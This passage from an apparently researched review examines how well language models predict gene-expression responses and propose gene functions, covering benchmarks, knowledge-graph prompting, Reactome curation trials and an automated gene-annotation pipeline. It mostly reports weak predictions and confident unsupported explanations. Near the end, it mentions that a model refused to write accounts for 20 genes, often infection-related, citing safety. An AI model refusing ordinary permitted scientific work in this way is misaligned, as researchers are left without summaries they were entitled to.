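A small Llama 3 model given no experimental results scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on whether expression changes, no better than chance. Its prompt included database summaries of both genes and instructions to weigh the evidence for and against. Wu and colleagues' system, SUMMER, also retrieves measured results for related gene pairs and prompts the model to compare them with the new pair. It scored 0.58 to 0.61 on whether expression changes and 0.62 to 0.69 on the direction. Averaging the retrieved results without a language model gave 0.55 to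 0.64 on whether expression changes but only 0.50 on the direction, so the model did help predict the direction.

Wu and colleagues also read 300 of SUMMER's answers to find out what went wrong. A common error was reversing cause and effect. Suppose gene C controls gene B, and gene A is related to C. Suppressing B should not affect A, because C influences B and not the other way around, but the model predicted a change in A.

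SUMMER did much better when it only had to describe what groups of genes with similar responses have in common. A molecular biologist judged its summaries at least as informative as the standard enrichment results in 92% of cases, and in agreement with the human annotation in 72%. Human experts had labelled one group (CMTR2, RBM14-RBM4, RBM4, UNCX and WDFY3) "unknown", and enrichment analysis found nothing significant. SUMMER described it as a set of genes for RNA processing that "converge on pathways related to mRNA stability, translation, and cellular differentiation". This may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it, and the summary contains no sign that it is a guess.

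### A mechanism for every drug

In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined why good explanations come with poor predictions. Their main test used drugs rather than gene suppression. Given a drug and a gene, from a set of 265 drugs and 2,000 genes, a model had to predict whether the drug changes the gene's expression in C32, a melanoma cell line. They started with the standard prompt from VCWorld, a published system that uses language models to simulate cells.

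One question was whether gemfibrozil, a drug that lowers blood fats, affects GADD45B, a gene involved in the response to stress. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, wrote that the drug activates the receptor PPARα, which makes the cells burn more fat, and that the resulting metabolic stress switches on the signalling proteins p38 and JNK, which raise GADD45B. It added that the mutations in C32 cells make them especially susceptible, and answered "yes". In the experiment, the drug had no significant effect on the gene.

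The prompt contained evidence against this explanation. It listed ten drugs that had been tested for their effect on GADD45B expression, of which four had changed it and six had not. The model relied mainly on one of the four, oleic acid, because it also acts on PPARα. It dismissed two of the negative results, saying those drugs act on other receptors, and didn't discuss the other four. The instructions encouraged this by describing the contrasting cases as supplementary and telling the model to "focus primarily on constructing the positive mechanism".

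With the same prompt, the older model Mistral 7B replied "yes" to 92.1% of the questions it answered, although only 29.0% of the test pairs were positive. Even if it had caught every positive, only about 31% of its "yes" answers would have been right (290 of 921 for every 1,000 questions answered). Its reported accuracy implies that about 29% were right, the same share as random answering would achieve. Both percentages assume that positives were equally common among the quarter of questions that Mistral left unanswered.

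Such a model would do even worse in practice, because responding genes are rarer than they were in the test. For each drug, Yuan and colleagues included the genes that responded, about 82 on average, but only 200 of those that didn't. About 4% of all 2,000 genes responded to a typical drug.

The bias towards "yes" was also strong in a small Llama model (80%) and noticeable in a small DeepSeek model (54%), but two Qwen3.5 models answered "yes" about as often as they should have, and GPT-5.4 mini did so too rarely (17%). A model can give the right number of "yes" answers but for the wrong pairs, so the rate alone doesn't show whether newer models predict better.

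### The gene-frequency shortcut

Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, while others hardly ever do. A method can therefore score well by learning which genes respond often, without learning anything about the drugs. Yuan and colleagues built a baseline that does exactly this. For each gene g, it predicts

π(g) = number of known drugs that changed g / number of known drugs with a result for g.

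GADD45B responded to 4 of the 11 drugs with known results, so the baseline gives it a score of 0.36 for every new drug. With results from 50 drugs, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.99 over all the test pairs. The best language model with the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 0.74.

A baseline that ignores the drug can score well when some genes respond to far more drugs than others. Suppose gene A responds to 90 of 100 drugs and gene B to 5. The baseline ranks every pair with A above every pair with B. This gives an AUROC of 0.93, because most positives involve A and most negatives involve B. But the baseline gives all 100 drugs the same score for A, so it does no better than chance at predicting which of them affect A.

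Yuan and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC separately for each gene and averaged the results. With the gene fixed, a method can score well only by ranking the drugs correctly. The baseline drops to exactly 0.5, and the standard prompt does little better.

The published within-gene scores for the standard prompt range from 0.39 to 0.49. Yuan and colleagues calculated them by multiplying each model's score by the share of questions it answered. They counted "insufficient evidence" as no answer, so that response lowered a model's score as much as garbled text did. The table removes the penalty for unanswered questions by dividing each published score by the answer rate. The last column gives the results for CORE, the alternative prompt that Yuan and colleagues propose.

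| Model | "Yes" answers, standard prompt | Within-gene AUROC, standard prompt | Within-gene AUROC, CORE prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 54% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 29% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The newer models were slightly better than chance at telling which drugs affect a given gene, but not nearly good enough to justify how confidently they described the mechanisms. All six models tested were small, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

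Two specialized systems trained on cell data, STATE and PerturbDiff, have the same problem. They scored 0.99 over all the drug–gene pairs but only 0.49 and 0.51 within genes. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) compares eight methods on six datasets and reports that a baseline built from the average of the training data remains competitive. Unlike these systems, language models give a reason for each prediction, which can make a guess based on a gene's usual behaviour look like knowledge of a mechanism.

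### Evidence for and against

CORE replaces the question "Could this drug affect this gene?" with a comparison. It uses a knowledge graph, a large network of recorded relations between drugs, genes, pathways and diseases, to find drugs similar to the new one. It then looks up what those drugs did to the same gene and separates the positive results from the negative ones. Each result counts as a vote, and more similar drugs get more weight. The score is

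positive votes / (positive votes + negative votes).

For gemfibrozil and GADD45B, the only positive vote came from oleic acid, with a weight of 0.382. The negative votes, led by ritonavir, clopidogrel and methylprednisolone, added up to 3.346. The score is therefore 0.382 / 3.728, or about 0.10. CORE averages this with the scores of genes that have responded similarly in the past, which gives 0.095.

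When Yuan and colleagues put this evidence in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered "no", with a probability of 0.095. But its explanation of the biology changed less than its answer. It still wrote that gemfibrozil works most like oleic acid, the only positive case listed in the new prompt, and then gave more weight to the negative votes. The researchers had instructed the model in the prompt to treat the calculated score as its default probability.

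This also explains much of CORE's apparent success. Mistral's score over all drug–gene pairs rose from 0.37 to 0.86, but the prompt now contained a good estimate that the model could copy, including how often the gene usually responds. Within individual genes, the improvement on the drug data was small. Qwen3.5-9B's published score rose by 17%, mostly because the model answered more questions. Without the penalty for unanswered questions, its score rose only from 0.54 to 0.57.

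The improvement was clearer when Yuan and colleagues applied CORE to PerturbQA, which has more related experiments and a knowledge graph that covers nearly all the genes. For K562 cells, Qwen3.5-9B scored about 0.51 with a SUMMER-style prompt and 0.63 with CORE. Adding up the votes without a language model gave the best within-gene results: 0.57 on the same drug data, 0.63 with all the available drug results, and 0.68 to 0.73 on the four PerturbQA cell lines. Paired positive and negative results therefore help predict which perturbations affect a gene, but most of the information is in the measurements.

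CORE is less useful for genes that databases barely cover. Only 27% of the genes in the drug test could be matched to the knowledge graph. The prompt instructs the model to treat a missing connection as missing information, not as evidence against an effect (the open-world assumption). But a model can still assume a connection that the graph lacks. One question was about the cancer drug elimusertib and LINC00824, a gene for a non-coding RNA. CORE couldn't find the drug in the graph, so it substituted drugs with similar names, including crizotinib, and marked the evidence as indirect. Qwen3.5-9B raised the calculated score from 0.41 to 1.0 and wrongly answered "yes".

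Language models may be more useful for choosing which experiments to compare. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* (2026) describes a method that predicts the effect of suppressing a gene from measured results for related genes. Choosing the nearest genes in a knowledge graph worked surprisingly well, and with a language model trained to choose the related genes, the method matched the best available. The paper presents it as a proof of concept because the training is expensive, and the method still needs experimental data from the cell line being studied.

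### Networks of correct links that predict badly

A wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the links in an explanation are false. Tewari and colleagues had GPT, Gemini and Claude models reconstruct three signalling networks, and tested whether the reconstructed networks could predict experiments. In the heart-cell network, the models recovered 37.7% to 63.9% of the reactions that specialists had assembled. They did worse downstream, where signals reach proteins that switch genes on and off, such as MEF2, and change the expression of heart-muscle genes.

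The first version of the study reported only how many of the known reactions the models found. A reviewer objected that a model could find many of them by proposing far too many links, and asked for measures that count the extra ones. Tewari and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. The heart-cell network has 106 components and therefore 11,236 possible directed connections, of which only 191 are in the specialists' version, so a model that proposed no links would have an accuracy of about 98%.

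They therefore added precision, the share of proposed links that appear in the specialists' network, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the network's links that a model found. Gemini had substantially higher precision than GPT or Claude, but the three had similar F1 scores, so none was clearly best overall. Even after pooling ten attempts by each model, 33 of the specialists' 191 links were missing.

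Tewari and colleagues turned each network into a simulation and compared its predictions with published experiments that the specialists had not used to build their own network.

| Network | Experiments | Specialists' network correct | Models' networks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-cell growth | 114 | 95% | 6–33% |
| Fibroblast activation | 83 | 82% | 17–22% |
| Response to stretching | 171 | 77–78% | 6–15% |

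The specialists' heart-cell network correctly predicts that the hormone angiotensin II and the drug isoproterenol make heart cells larger and change the expression of a characteristic set of genes. The generated networks reproduce only part of this pattern.

These low scores came from missing links. Tewari and colleagues removed every link that wasn't in the specialists' network before running the main simulations, so all the remaining links were correct by that standard, but there were too few of them. A signal that has to pass through four steps gets through only if all four are present. If a model recovers each step with a probability of 0.64, independently of the others, it recovers the whole chain only 17% of the time (0.64⁴). Real networks have alternative routes, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows how a network with most of its links can still fail to predict most responses.

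Putting the extra links back made little difference to the heart-cell and stretching networks, and in some cases made them less accurate, but it substantially improved the fibroblast network. Tewari and colleagues suggest having more connections may have helped, which could mean some of the extra links are real or happen to bridge gaps left by missing ones.

The same thing happened with the metabolism of *E. coli*, where the models recovered up to 91% of the reactions linked to genes. Most of the resulting simulations either had no valid solution or predicted that the bacteria couldn't grow on any of the 14 nutrients tested, though a few of the networks from Gemini and Claude came close to the accuracy of the curated network.

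Newer models have improved on this test, but slowly. In *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, the first version of the study, Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman (2025) reported that older models recovered 24% to 58% of the reactions and correctly predicted 5% to 26% of the responses. The 2026 models recovered 24% to 65% of the reactions and correctly predicted 6% to 33% of the responses.

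### Training on flawed rationales

Rationales can also be useful as training material. In *SynthPert*, Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) used them to train a small model to predict perturbation responses. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini questions from PerturbQA together with the measured answers and asked it to explain each result. A second language model graded the explanations for logic and biological relevance, and the team kept only those it rated "excellent". They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 of these explanations.

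The trained model chose correctly between "up", "down" and "no change" in 89% of cases, compared with 52% for o4-mini, which had written the explanations. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "no change" would be correct for about 85% of the genes. In a separate test, Phillips and colleagues left RPE1 cells out of the training. The model scored 87% on those cells, where always answering "no change" would score about 86%.

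The model did improve on other measures. Its AUROC for predicting whether expression changes was 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.61 for SUMMER. It was also much better than o4-mini at identifying genes whose expression falls, although it found only 14% of those whose expression rises. When Phillips and colleagues trained the same model directly on the measured results, without explanations, its AUROC was only about 0.6. But its accuracy was 52%, far worse than always answering "no change", so that training may have gone badly. They didn't compare either model with a gene-frequency baseline.

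Many of the explanations were partly wrong. In one example, o4-mini had to explain why suppressing PFDN2, a gene for a protein that helps other proteins fold, doesn't change the expression of VDAC3. Phillips and colleagues judged two of the five statements they checked to be false. The explanation ends with the claim that experiments in these cells show no significant change. That result is correct, but o4-mini had been given the answer and had no experiment to refer to.

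Phillips and colleagues checked each sentence in 17 explanations from the trained model to see whether more accurate explanations go with better predictions. On average, 92% of the statements were true when the prediction was right and 76% when it was wrong. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it. Even if the difference is real, it would be of limited use to a reader, because about three-quarters of the statements in an explanation for a wrong prediction would still be true.

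The explanation and the answer can also disagree. Phillips and colleagues list one example as a wrong prediction of "no change", but in it the model explains at length why suppressing COA5 should lower the expression of RPLP0, and expression did fall. Either they mislabelled the example or the model's answer didn't follow from its explanation.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its factual accuracy. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because they never trained one model on accurate explanations and another on inaccurate ones. Every explanation came with the correct outcome, so the model could learn from the outcomes even where the biology was wrong. A direct test would train three models on the same outcomes, one with true explanations, one with false ones and one with explanations swapped between unrelated genes.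 If all three predicted equally well, the content of the explanations would hardly matter for prediction.

Phillips and colleagues found that o4-mini described the pathways of well-annotated genes well. But when the literature didn't connect a poorly annotated gene to a pathway, its explanations treated the two as unconnected without stating that this was an assumption. This is the opposite of asserting an unsupported link, but it also presents an assumption as fact. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The model that graded the explanations had no literature to check them against, so an explanation with this flaw could still be rated "excellent" and end up in the training data.

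## When is a guessed link worth having?

A model that stated only published gene–pathway links could not suggest any pathway for ANKRD39. Every new hypothesis is unsupported when someone first proposes it, and biologists form many of theirs the way models do, for example by reasoning from related genes. Some links that look like guesses have also been published already but not yet added to databases.

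Even a guess that is usually wrong can be useful. If a gene belongs to ten of Reactome's 2,825 human pathways, a pathway picked at random is right about once in 280 attempts. If, for illustration, a model were right once in ten attempts, it would be right 28 times as often, and a laboratory that tested seven independent guesses would have a slightly better than even chance of confirming at least one. The value of the guesses depends on how often they are right and how much it costs to test them.

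### From fish oil to Raynaud's disease

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up. He had no new data, only two sets of published papers. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts, papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily, and papers on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids reduces both. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that Swanson looked for pairs of literatures with no articles in common, whose researchers were unaware of each other's work. His inference has three parts:

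- A–B: fish oil reduces blood viscosity and platelet clumping.
- B–C: people with Raynaud's tend to have high blood viscosity and platelet clumping.
- A–C: fish oil may relieve Raynaud's.

Only the A–C link is new, and it doesn't follow from the other two. The disease might cause the thick blood, or fish oil might thin it too little to matter. GPT-4's claim that SHKBP1 links WNK kinases to a cullin 3 ligase has the same form, since SHKBP1 binds cullin 3 and a cullin 3 ligase acts on the kinases. But GPT-4 stated its conclusion as fact, whereas Swanson offered his as a hypothesis for others to test.

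DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah at Albany Medical College ran a controlled trial with 32 patients, published as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes. Among patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack at one of the follow-up tests, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit.

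Swanson (1989) cited an early report of the trial as support for his method in a letter titled *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*. The trial supports the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, although the groups were small. But it measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers, so it doesn't show that viscosity or platelets explain the link.

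One success also doesn't show how often such inferences are right. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a program to list everything connected to Raynaud's through shared intermediates. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of relevance. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, ranked 166th and 458th on the same measures in the migraine list. These ranks show that shared intermediates alone produce far more candidates than anyone could test, though they don't measure Swanson's method directly, because he didn't search this way.

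### Two trials by Reactome's curators

Reactome's curators have tested whether language models can find genes missing from the database's pathways. In early 2023, they gave ChatGPT the 68 proteins recorded for the circadian clock, which controls the body's daily rhythm, and asked which others belonged there (Tiwari, Matthews and colleagues, *ChatGPT usage in the Reactome curation process*, 2023). ChatGPT suggested 13. The curators confirmed the roles of seven, could not confirm five, and judged the description of one, DEAF1, to be wrong. ChatGPT fabricated more than 90% of the references it gave.

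Two of the five unconfirmed proteins, PER3 and RORC, appear in review articles that the curators read for the manual half of the same trial, and both are on the curators' final list of proteins to add. Nine of the 13 suggestions were therefore worth having. In a note on CRYM, another unconfirmed protein, the curators asked whether the suggestion referred to a crystallin or a plant protein called CRY, so ChatGPT may have confused the names.

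ChatGPT found five useful proteins that the two review articles had left out, and missed five that they included. But every protein on the final list already had published evidence for its role. ChatGPT's suggestions filled gaps in the database rather than in biological knowledge, so the curators could check them by reading the literature.

ChatGPT's suggestions saved little time. Each took 42 minutes on average to process, compared with 46 minutes for a protein from a review article. In both cases, the curators spent 30 of those minutes finding further references and writing a summary. If they had spent the other 12 minutes on each of ChatGPT's 13 suggestions and written up only the nine useful ones, each useful protein would have taken about 47 minutes.

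*Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways* (Wu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful system built around GPT-4o mini. It starts with proteins that a statistical model predicts are likely to interact with the gene. That model combines 106 kinds of data, many based on co-expression. The system then finds the pathways these proteins belong to, searches PubMed for relevant abstracts and has the language model summarize the evidence. The prompts instruct the language model to use only the supplied text and not to speculate.

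Five curators tried the system on 19 genes and rated the results good for four, acceptable for seven and bad for eight. Four of the bad results dealt mainly with the gene's predicted partners, and for one of these, CHD1, a curator noted that the model may have "over-reasoned". For HABP2, the model didn't recognize FSAP as another name for the same protein and described the two as interacting. The system found nothing for two other entries, although a manual search found several useful papers. One of the acceptable summaries, on HES6, may have overstated the gene's role in fat cell formation because it relied on one paper.

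Wu, Matthews and colleagues also ran the system on 545 genes that were absent from an old release of Reactome but present in a later one. It produced summaries for 326, which resembled the curators' later annotations much more closely than randomly paired texts did. This is a weak test, because a summary can match the right annotation in subject matter and still get the mechanism wrong. The ratings for the 19 genes are more informative, though the sample is small and the curators chose the genes themselves.

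### Correct answers that count as errors

Incomplete records can also make a model look worse than it is. *Understanding False Positives in Ontology-Grounded Concept Recognition* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in which a language model labels passages from papers with GO's biological processes. In 20 passages, the model assigned 104 labels that were not in the answer key. The researchers compared each label with the passage and sorted the real errors using a scheme called FP-TAX.

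The passages supported 18 of the 104 labels (17.3%). For example, one passage describes how light-sensitive cells in the eye build and maintain their outer segments, and the model labelled it "photoreceptor cell outer segment organization". The answer key could not contain this term because annotators compiled the key in 2010 and GO added the term in 2011. The key also had errors, including the label "parturition" for a passage that merely contained the word "postnatal".

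The other 86 labels were errors, and the published percentages imply that about two-thirds of them overstated the evidence. In 31 cases, the model turned a limited observation into a broader process. In another 28, it added a causal step that the passage didn't contain, such as programmed cell death where the text mentioned only "degeneration". The sample is too small to give a reliable rate. The 18 valid labels don't show whether models can discover functions, because the evidence for each was in the passage given to the model.

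### Hypotheses about pairs with no shared literature

In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) studied links with little or no literature. They combined KEGG, UniProt and Rhea (a database of biochemical reactions) into a network of 17,449 entities, and selected 550 paths that lead from an enzyme-related entity to a rare disease through several recorded steps. For 520 of the paths, a PubMed search found no paper that mentioned both ends. Three experts judged none of the paths invalid, but considered only about 40% directly supported at every step. Many of the others passed through highly connected entries, such as one inherited enzyme deficiency.

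Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, had to write a testable hypothesis for each path under four conditions: with only the enzyme, with the enzyme and the disease, and with the full path under each of two sets of instructions. Other language models scored the 13,200 hypotheses from 1 to 5 on relevance, mechanistic detail, testability, novelty and evidence proportionality, or how well the strength of a claim matches the evidence given to the model that wrote it. The three experts scored evidence proportionality for 55 of the paths without knowing which condition each hypothesis came from.

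| Information given | Total score out of 25 (model judges) | Evidence proportionality (model judges) | Evidence proportionality (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 12.43 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| Enzyme and disease | 16.68 | 2.58 | 2.11 |
| Full path, condensed into a hypothesis | 15.14 | 2.81 | 3.48 |
| Full path, interpreted step by step first | 14.96 | 2.78 | 3.18 |

The models wrote the best-rated hypotheses when they were given both ends of the path but none of the steps between, which left them free to fill the gap with whatever mechanism sounded best. On 50 of the 55 paths, all three experts flagged these hypotheses for speculative leaps. The model judges' scores barely reflected this problem. On evidence proportionality, they scored hypotheses written from the full path only about 0.2 points higher than these, while the experts scored them more than a point higher.

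When the models were given only the enzyme, their hypotheses were mostly about common conditions such as Alzheimer's and type 2 diabetes. The input did not identify the rare disease at the other end of the link, so low relevance scores were unavoidable. But these hypotheses still averaged 4.04 out of 5 for testability, so a model can propose a well-designed experiment for an idea unrelated to the evidence.

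To check whether the models used the paths, Okonkwo and colleagues shuffled the intermediate steps and kept both ends fixed. Evidence proportionality fell from 2.81 to 2.01 with the first set of instructions, while novelty barely changed, which suggests that the order of the steps influenced what the models wrote. But part of the drop may have occurred simply because a scrambled path doesn't support any mechanism, however closely a model follows it. The benefit of a path also varied. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher on evidence proportionality without the path than with it, and on long paths models tended to pick one strong step and ignore the enzyme or the disease.

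The study measures how well the models kept to their evidence, not whether their hypotheses were right. Nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory, so some of the speculative links may turn out to be correct. But a link isn't likely just because no paper mentions both of the things it connects, since most enzymes have no particular connection to most rare diseases.

### What laboratory tests can show

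When a laboratory confirms a guessed link, the result means little unless the laboratory also reports how many guesses failed. A team that reports three confirmed links may have tested four links or forty.

Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, avoided the long wait for an experiment by giving a model-based system a question whose answer they already had. The question was how genes move between bacteria, which experiments had taken years to resolve, and the results were still unpublished. The system arrived at the mechanism the experiments had found. This is stronger evidence than a plausible essay, because the system could not have copied the finding from a publication. But one question, chosen by people who knew the answer, doesn't provide a success rate. Explaining bacterial gene transfer is also a different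 problem from working out what a little-studied human gene does.

Robin and Co-Scientist, two systems that generate biomedical hypotheses, have also had some of their proposals validated. The trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International reports a commentary by Elemento, who points out that the validated hypotheses largely recombine published facts, such as known drug mechanisms and established pathways. That doesn't make them less valuable, since Swanson's inference did the same. But these successes are little evidence of how well such systems would do on genes such as ANKRD39, which have hardly any published facts to recombine.

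Automated laboratories could make it easier to count the guessed links that fail. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) connected language-model agents to automated equipment that grows cells and measures the small molecules in them. They guided the agents with formal logic, fixed vocabularies and experimental constraints because language models often handle logical structure poorly. A system like this can test a series of proposals under the same conditions and record every result, including negative ones.

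### Can experts filter out the bad guesses?

One defence of gap-filling is that a wrong guess does no harm if an expert checks it before anyone relies on it. HypoKG offers some support, since the experts agreed on nearly all the speculative leaps. But they were looking for this fault and had four hypotheses about the same enzyme and disease side by side. A biologist who asks a chatbot about a gene usually sees only one answer. The wording doesn't help either, since Ye found that GPT-4.1 phrased unsupported claims as cautiously as supported ones.

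A check can also reject good suggestions, as the curators' first verdict on PER3 and RORC shows. The curators spent 12 minutes per suggestion confirming statements and finding key references. At that rate, checking all 13,200 HypoKG hypotheses would take 2,640 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Fabricated references make checking take longer, because the expert has to search for papers that don't exist before looking for real ones.

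Reading the literature can settle whether a guessed link is real only if someone has published the answer. An expert may find the paper for a link that is missing from a database and add it, but a search can't settle a link that nobody has studied. If the model has stated an unstudied link as fact, the expert may spend time looking for a source when the useful next step is an experiment.

### What a usable hypothesis contains

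A reader needs to know which step of an answer the model has assumed and what the assumption is based on, not just that the whole answer is a hypothesis. Okonkwo and colleagues told the models given only the enzyme to start their answers with "We hypothesize that" and to state which results would confirm or refute the idea. The experts still gave these hypotheses the lowest possible average score for evidence proportionality.

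GPT-4 listed ANKRD39 among the proteins involved with cullin–RING ligases. That sentence could be rewritten to propose a test, based on the finding by Ohta and colleagues that cells with less cullin 3 contain more WNK1.

| Part | Content for ANKRD39 |
|---|---|
| What is known | No published experiment shows a role in cullin–RING ligases |
| Assumed step | ANKRD39 helps the KLHL3 ligase mark WNK1 for destruction |
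| Basis | It is in a cluster of interacting proteins with KLHL3 and the WNK kinases, and an automated annotation predicts ubiquitin transferase activity |
| Prediction | Cells with less ANKRD39 will contain more WNK1 |
| Refuting result | WNK1 stays the same when ANKRD39 is reduced, while reducing cullin 3 in the same cells raises it |

This version claims much less than "regulator of cullin–RING ligases", but a laboratory could show it to be wrong. The comparison with cullin 3 is essential because, without it, an unchanged level of WNK1 might only mean that the measurement had failed. A negative result would rule out only this role under the conditions tested, and ANKRD39 might still be connected to the ligases in other ways.

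The basis should also indicate what kind of evidence it is. The current Reactome tool lets curators choose between protein interactions shown by experiments and those predicted by a statistical model, so they know which kind a suggested pathway is based on. In Reactome's human-written pathways, according to *Reactome and ORCID*, curators also enter a reaction as a "Black box" when the literature lacks the information to describe it fully. The pathway remains usable, and readers can see where the mechanism is unknown.

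## How can a model be made to mark what is not known?

Giving a model papers is not enough to make it mark a gene's function as unknown. When Huang and colleagues added abstracts to their prompts, most models did no better at listing a gene's functions. Developers could retrain models with scoring that penalizes wrong guesses, but a biologist who uses a commercial model can't. Most of the remedies researchers have tested therefore leave the model unchanged and instead control its source texts, check its output, or change the question.

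### Separating the reading from the writing

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman built Affinage so that the model that writes about a gene never searches for evidence and never sees a paper. The pipeline has three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A program without a language model searches PubMed for papers with the gene's symbol or one of its other names in the title. If it finds fewer than ten, it searches abstracts too. It discards papers that list many genes, and papers about a different gene that shares a name with this one.
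2. **Reading.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the abstracts and keeps a finding only if a direct experiment supports it. Besides correlations and untested predictions, it leaves out hypotheses that a paper merely discusses and claims that a paper raises and refutes. The pipeline stores each finding with its experimental method, date and source.
3. **Synthesis.** Claude Opus 4.8 writes the gene's account from the stored findings alone. It cites each finding by number, and a program replaces the number with the reference.

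Because the model cites the supplied papers by number, it has little opportunity to invent a reference. In Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote the essay first and a search then attached papers, whereas here the model is given the papers before it writes. Still, in 66 of 19,293 gene records, the account contains a reference that matches none of the supplied papers, usually because the model typed an identifier itself and got it wrong.

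If the reading step finds nothing, the program searches again under the protein's full name. This helps distinguish an unstudied gene from one studied under another name.

### Twenty genes with no known mechanism

To choose the models, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman assembled 100 test genes, about half of them deliberately difficult. For 20 of these, the retrieved papers establish no mechanism, so the correct output is no account. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an account for 19 of the 20, while versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 each wrote an account for one.

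All four versions worked from the same papers, so the difference came from the model. A strict reading step did not stop Opus 4.5 from filling the gap, and a future version could do the same. Anyone running such a pipeline would have to repeat this test whenever the model changes.

A more common quality measure was barely affected by the problem. A different language model, from the Mistral family, checked the claims in each set of accounts against the retrieved abstracts and found support for 94.8% of the claims written by Opus 4.5 and 95.6% of those written by Opus 4.8. Because this measure averages over all the claims about 100 genes, it can stay high even when 19 of the accounts should not have been written.

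Di Bernardo and Cheeseman also gave the abstracts directly to the writing model, without the reading step. It produced no substantive account for any of the 100 genes, compared with 77 to 80 for the two-stage versions. The pipeline depends on the reading step, but this doesn't show that the step prevents invention, since the single-stage versions failed by writing too little.

Two further tests checked whether the model relied on its memory. In the empty-corpus probe, it received the names of 18 genes and no papers, and declined to write about any of them. In the wrong-corpus probe, it received the identity of one gene and the abstracts for another. A model that relied on memory would describe the named gene and cite papers it had not been given. In 18 attempts, the model never cited an outside paper, refused eight times, and wrote ten accounts based on the supplied abstracts.

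Di Bernardo and Cheeseman count all 18 as evidence that the accounts come from the papers. But the model wrote the ten accounts from papers about the wrong gene, so it may not detect the error if retrieval confuses two genes. The citation criterion is also fairly weak if the model cites by number, since a paper outside the supplied set has no number.

### How accurate the accounts are

The Mistral-family model checked 388 claims about the test genes against the abstracts, and Di Bernardo and Cheeseman then checked every claim it had flagged. They judged one of the 388 claims (0.26%) to be a genuine error and found no contradictions. The figure would not include errors the checking model failed to flag.

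The rare errors involved related genes. An account of SLC16A4, for example, included the role of its relative SLC16A3 in sugar metabolism, because the retrieved papers mention both. GPT-4 made similar mistakes from memory, linking diseases to the wrong gene when two genes had similar names. Restricting a model to real papers makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

For the whole genome, the checking model assessed 97,111 claims. It flagged 2.05% and classified 28 (0.029%) as contradicting the abstracts. Nobody has reviewed these flags, but almost all those in the smaller sample were false alarms, so the true error rate is probably well below 2%. These rates measure agreement with abstracts, so an account that repeats an abstract's overstatement counts as supported.

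### What a blank record means

Affinage has no usable account for 1,896 genes, or 9.8% of the total. For 1,514 of them, UniProt has no substantial description of the function either. The other 382 show that a blank record can have several causes:

- For 320 genes, UniProt's description doesn't rest on a published experiment. Curators inferred the function from related genes, for example, or gave no source.
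- For 42 genes, UniProt lists experimental evidence and the retrieved papers were relevant, but the reading step extracted nothing.
- For 20 genes, the model refused to write for safety reasons. Such refusals were especially common for genes involved in infection.

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman treat the 320 omissions as correct, which they are under their rule. But some of the omitted functions are known by GO's standard, which accepts reviewed inferences from related genes. A blank is much more informative if the record states the reason for it.

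Another cause, which no later check can detect, is that the search can miss a paper that never names the gene in its title, and nothing in the record shows that the paper exists. Affinage also reads only abstracts. In a trial with full texts, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman could obtain about 46% of the cited papers. The reading step extracted 16.2% more findings but used about 15 times as many tokens, and the judge rated the resulting accounts no better. However, they counted the extra findings on 76 genes that already had a substantial account from abstracts alone. For a gene with no account, a single experiment described in the body of a paper could matter much more.

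The abstract-only version cost $0.13 per gene on average and $2,505 for the whole genome, and an update only has to process genes with new papers.

### Keeping doubt out of the prose

Affinage instructs the writing model to make the account declarative and unhedged. Uncertainty goes into a separate field, which lists the questions still open after each study. For LENG8, the account states plainly that the protein diverts faulty RNA towards destruction, and the separate field lists the structural basis for how the cell recognizes such RNA as unknown.

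There is a good case for recording what is unknown in a separate field. Readers learned little about the evidence from the hedges in GPT-4's essays, and a program can search that field. The reading step also scores each finding by the strength of its method and the amount of evidence.

The drawback is that a link based on one binding experiment can read exactly like one that also rests on mutants and a crystal structure. A reader has to open the other fields to see the difference. Naming the experiment in the account could avoid this without a return to vague hedges. For example, "the two proteins bind in cell extracts" could replace "the two proteins act together".

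### Checking claims against databases

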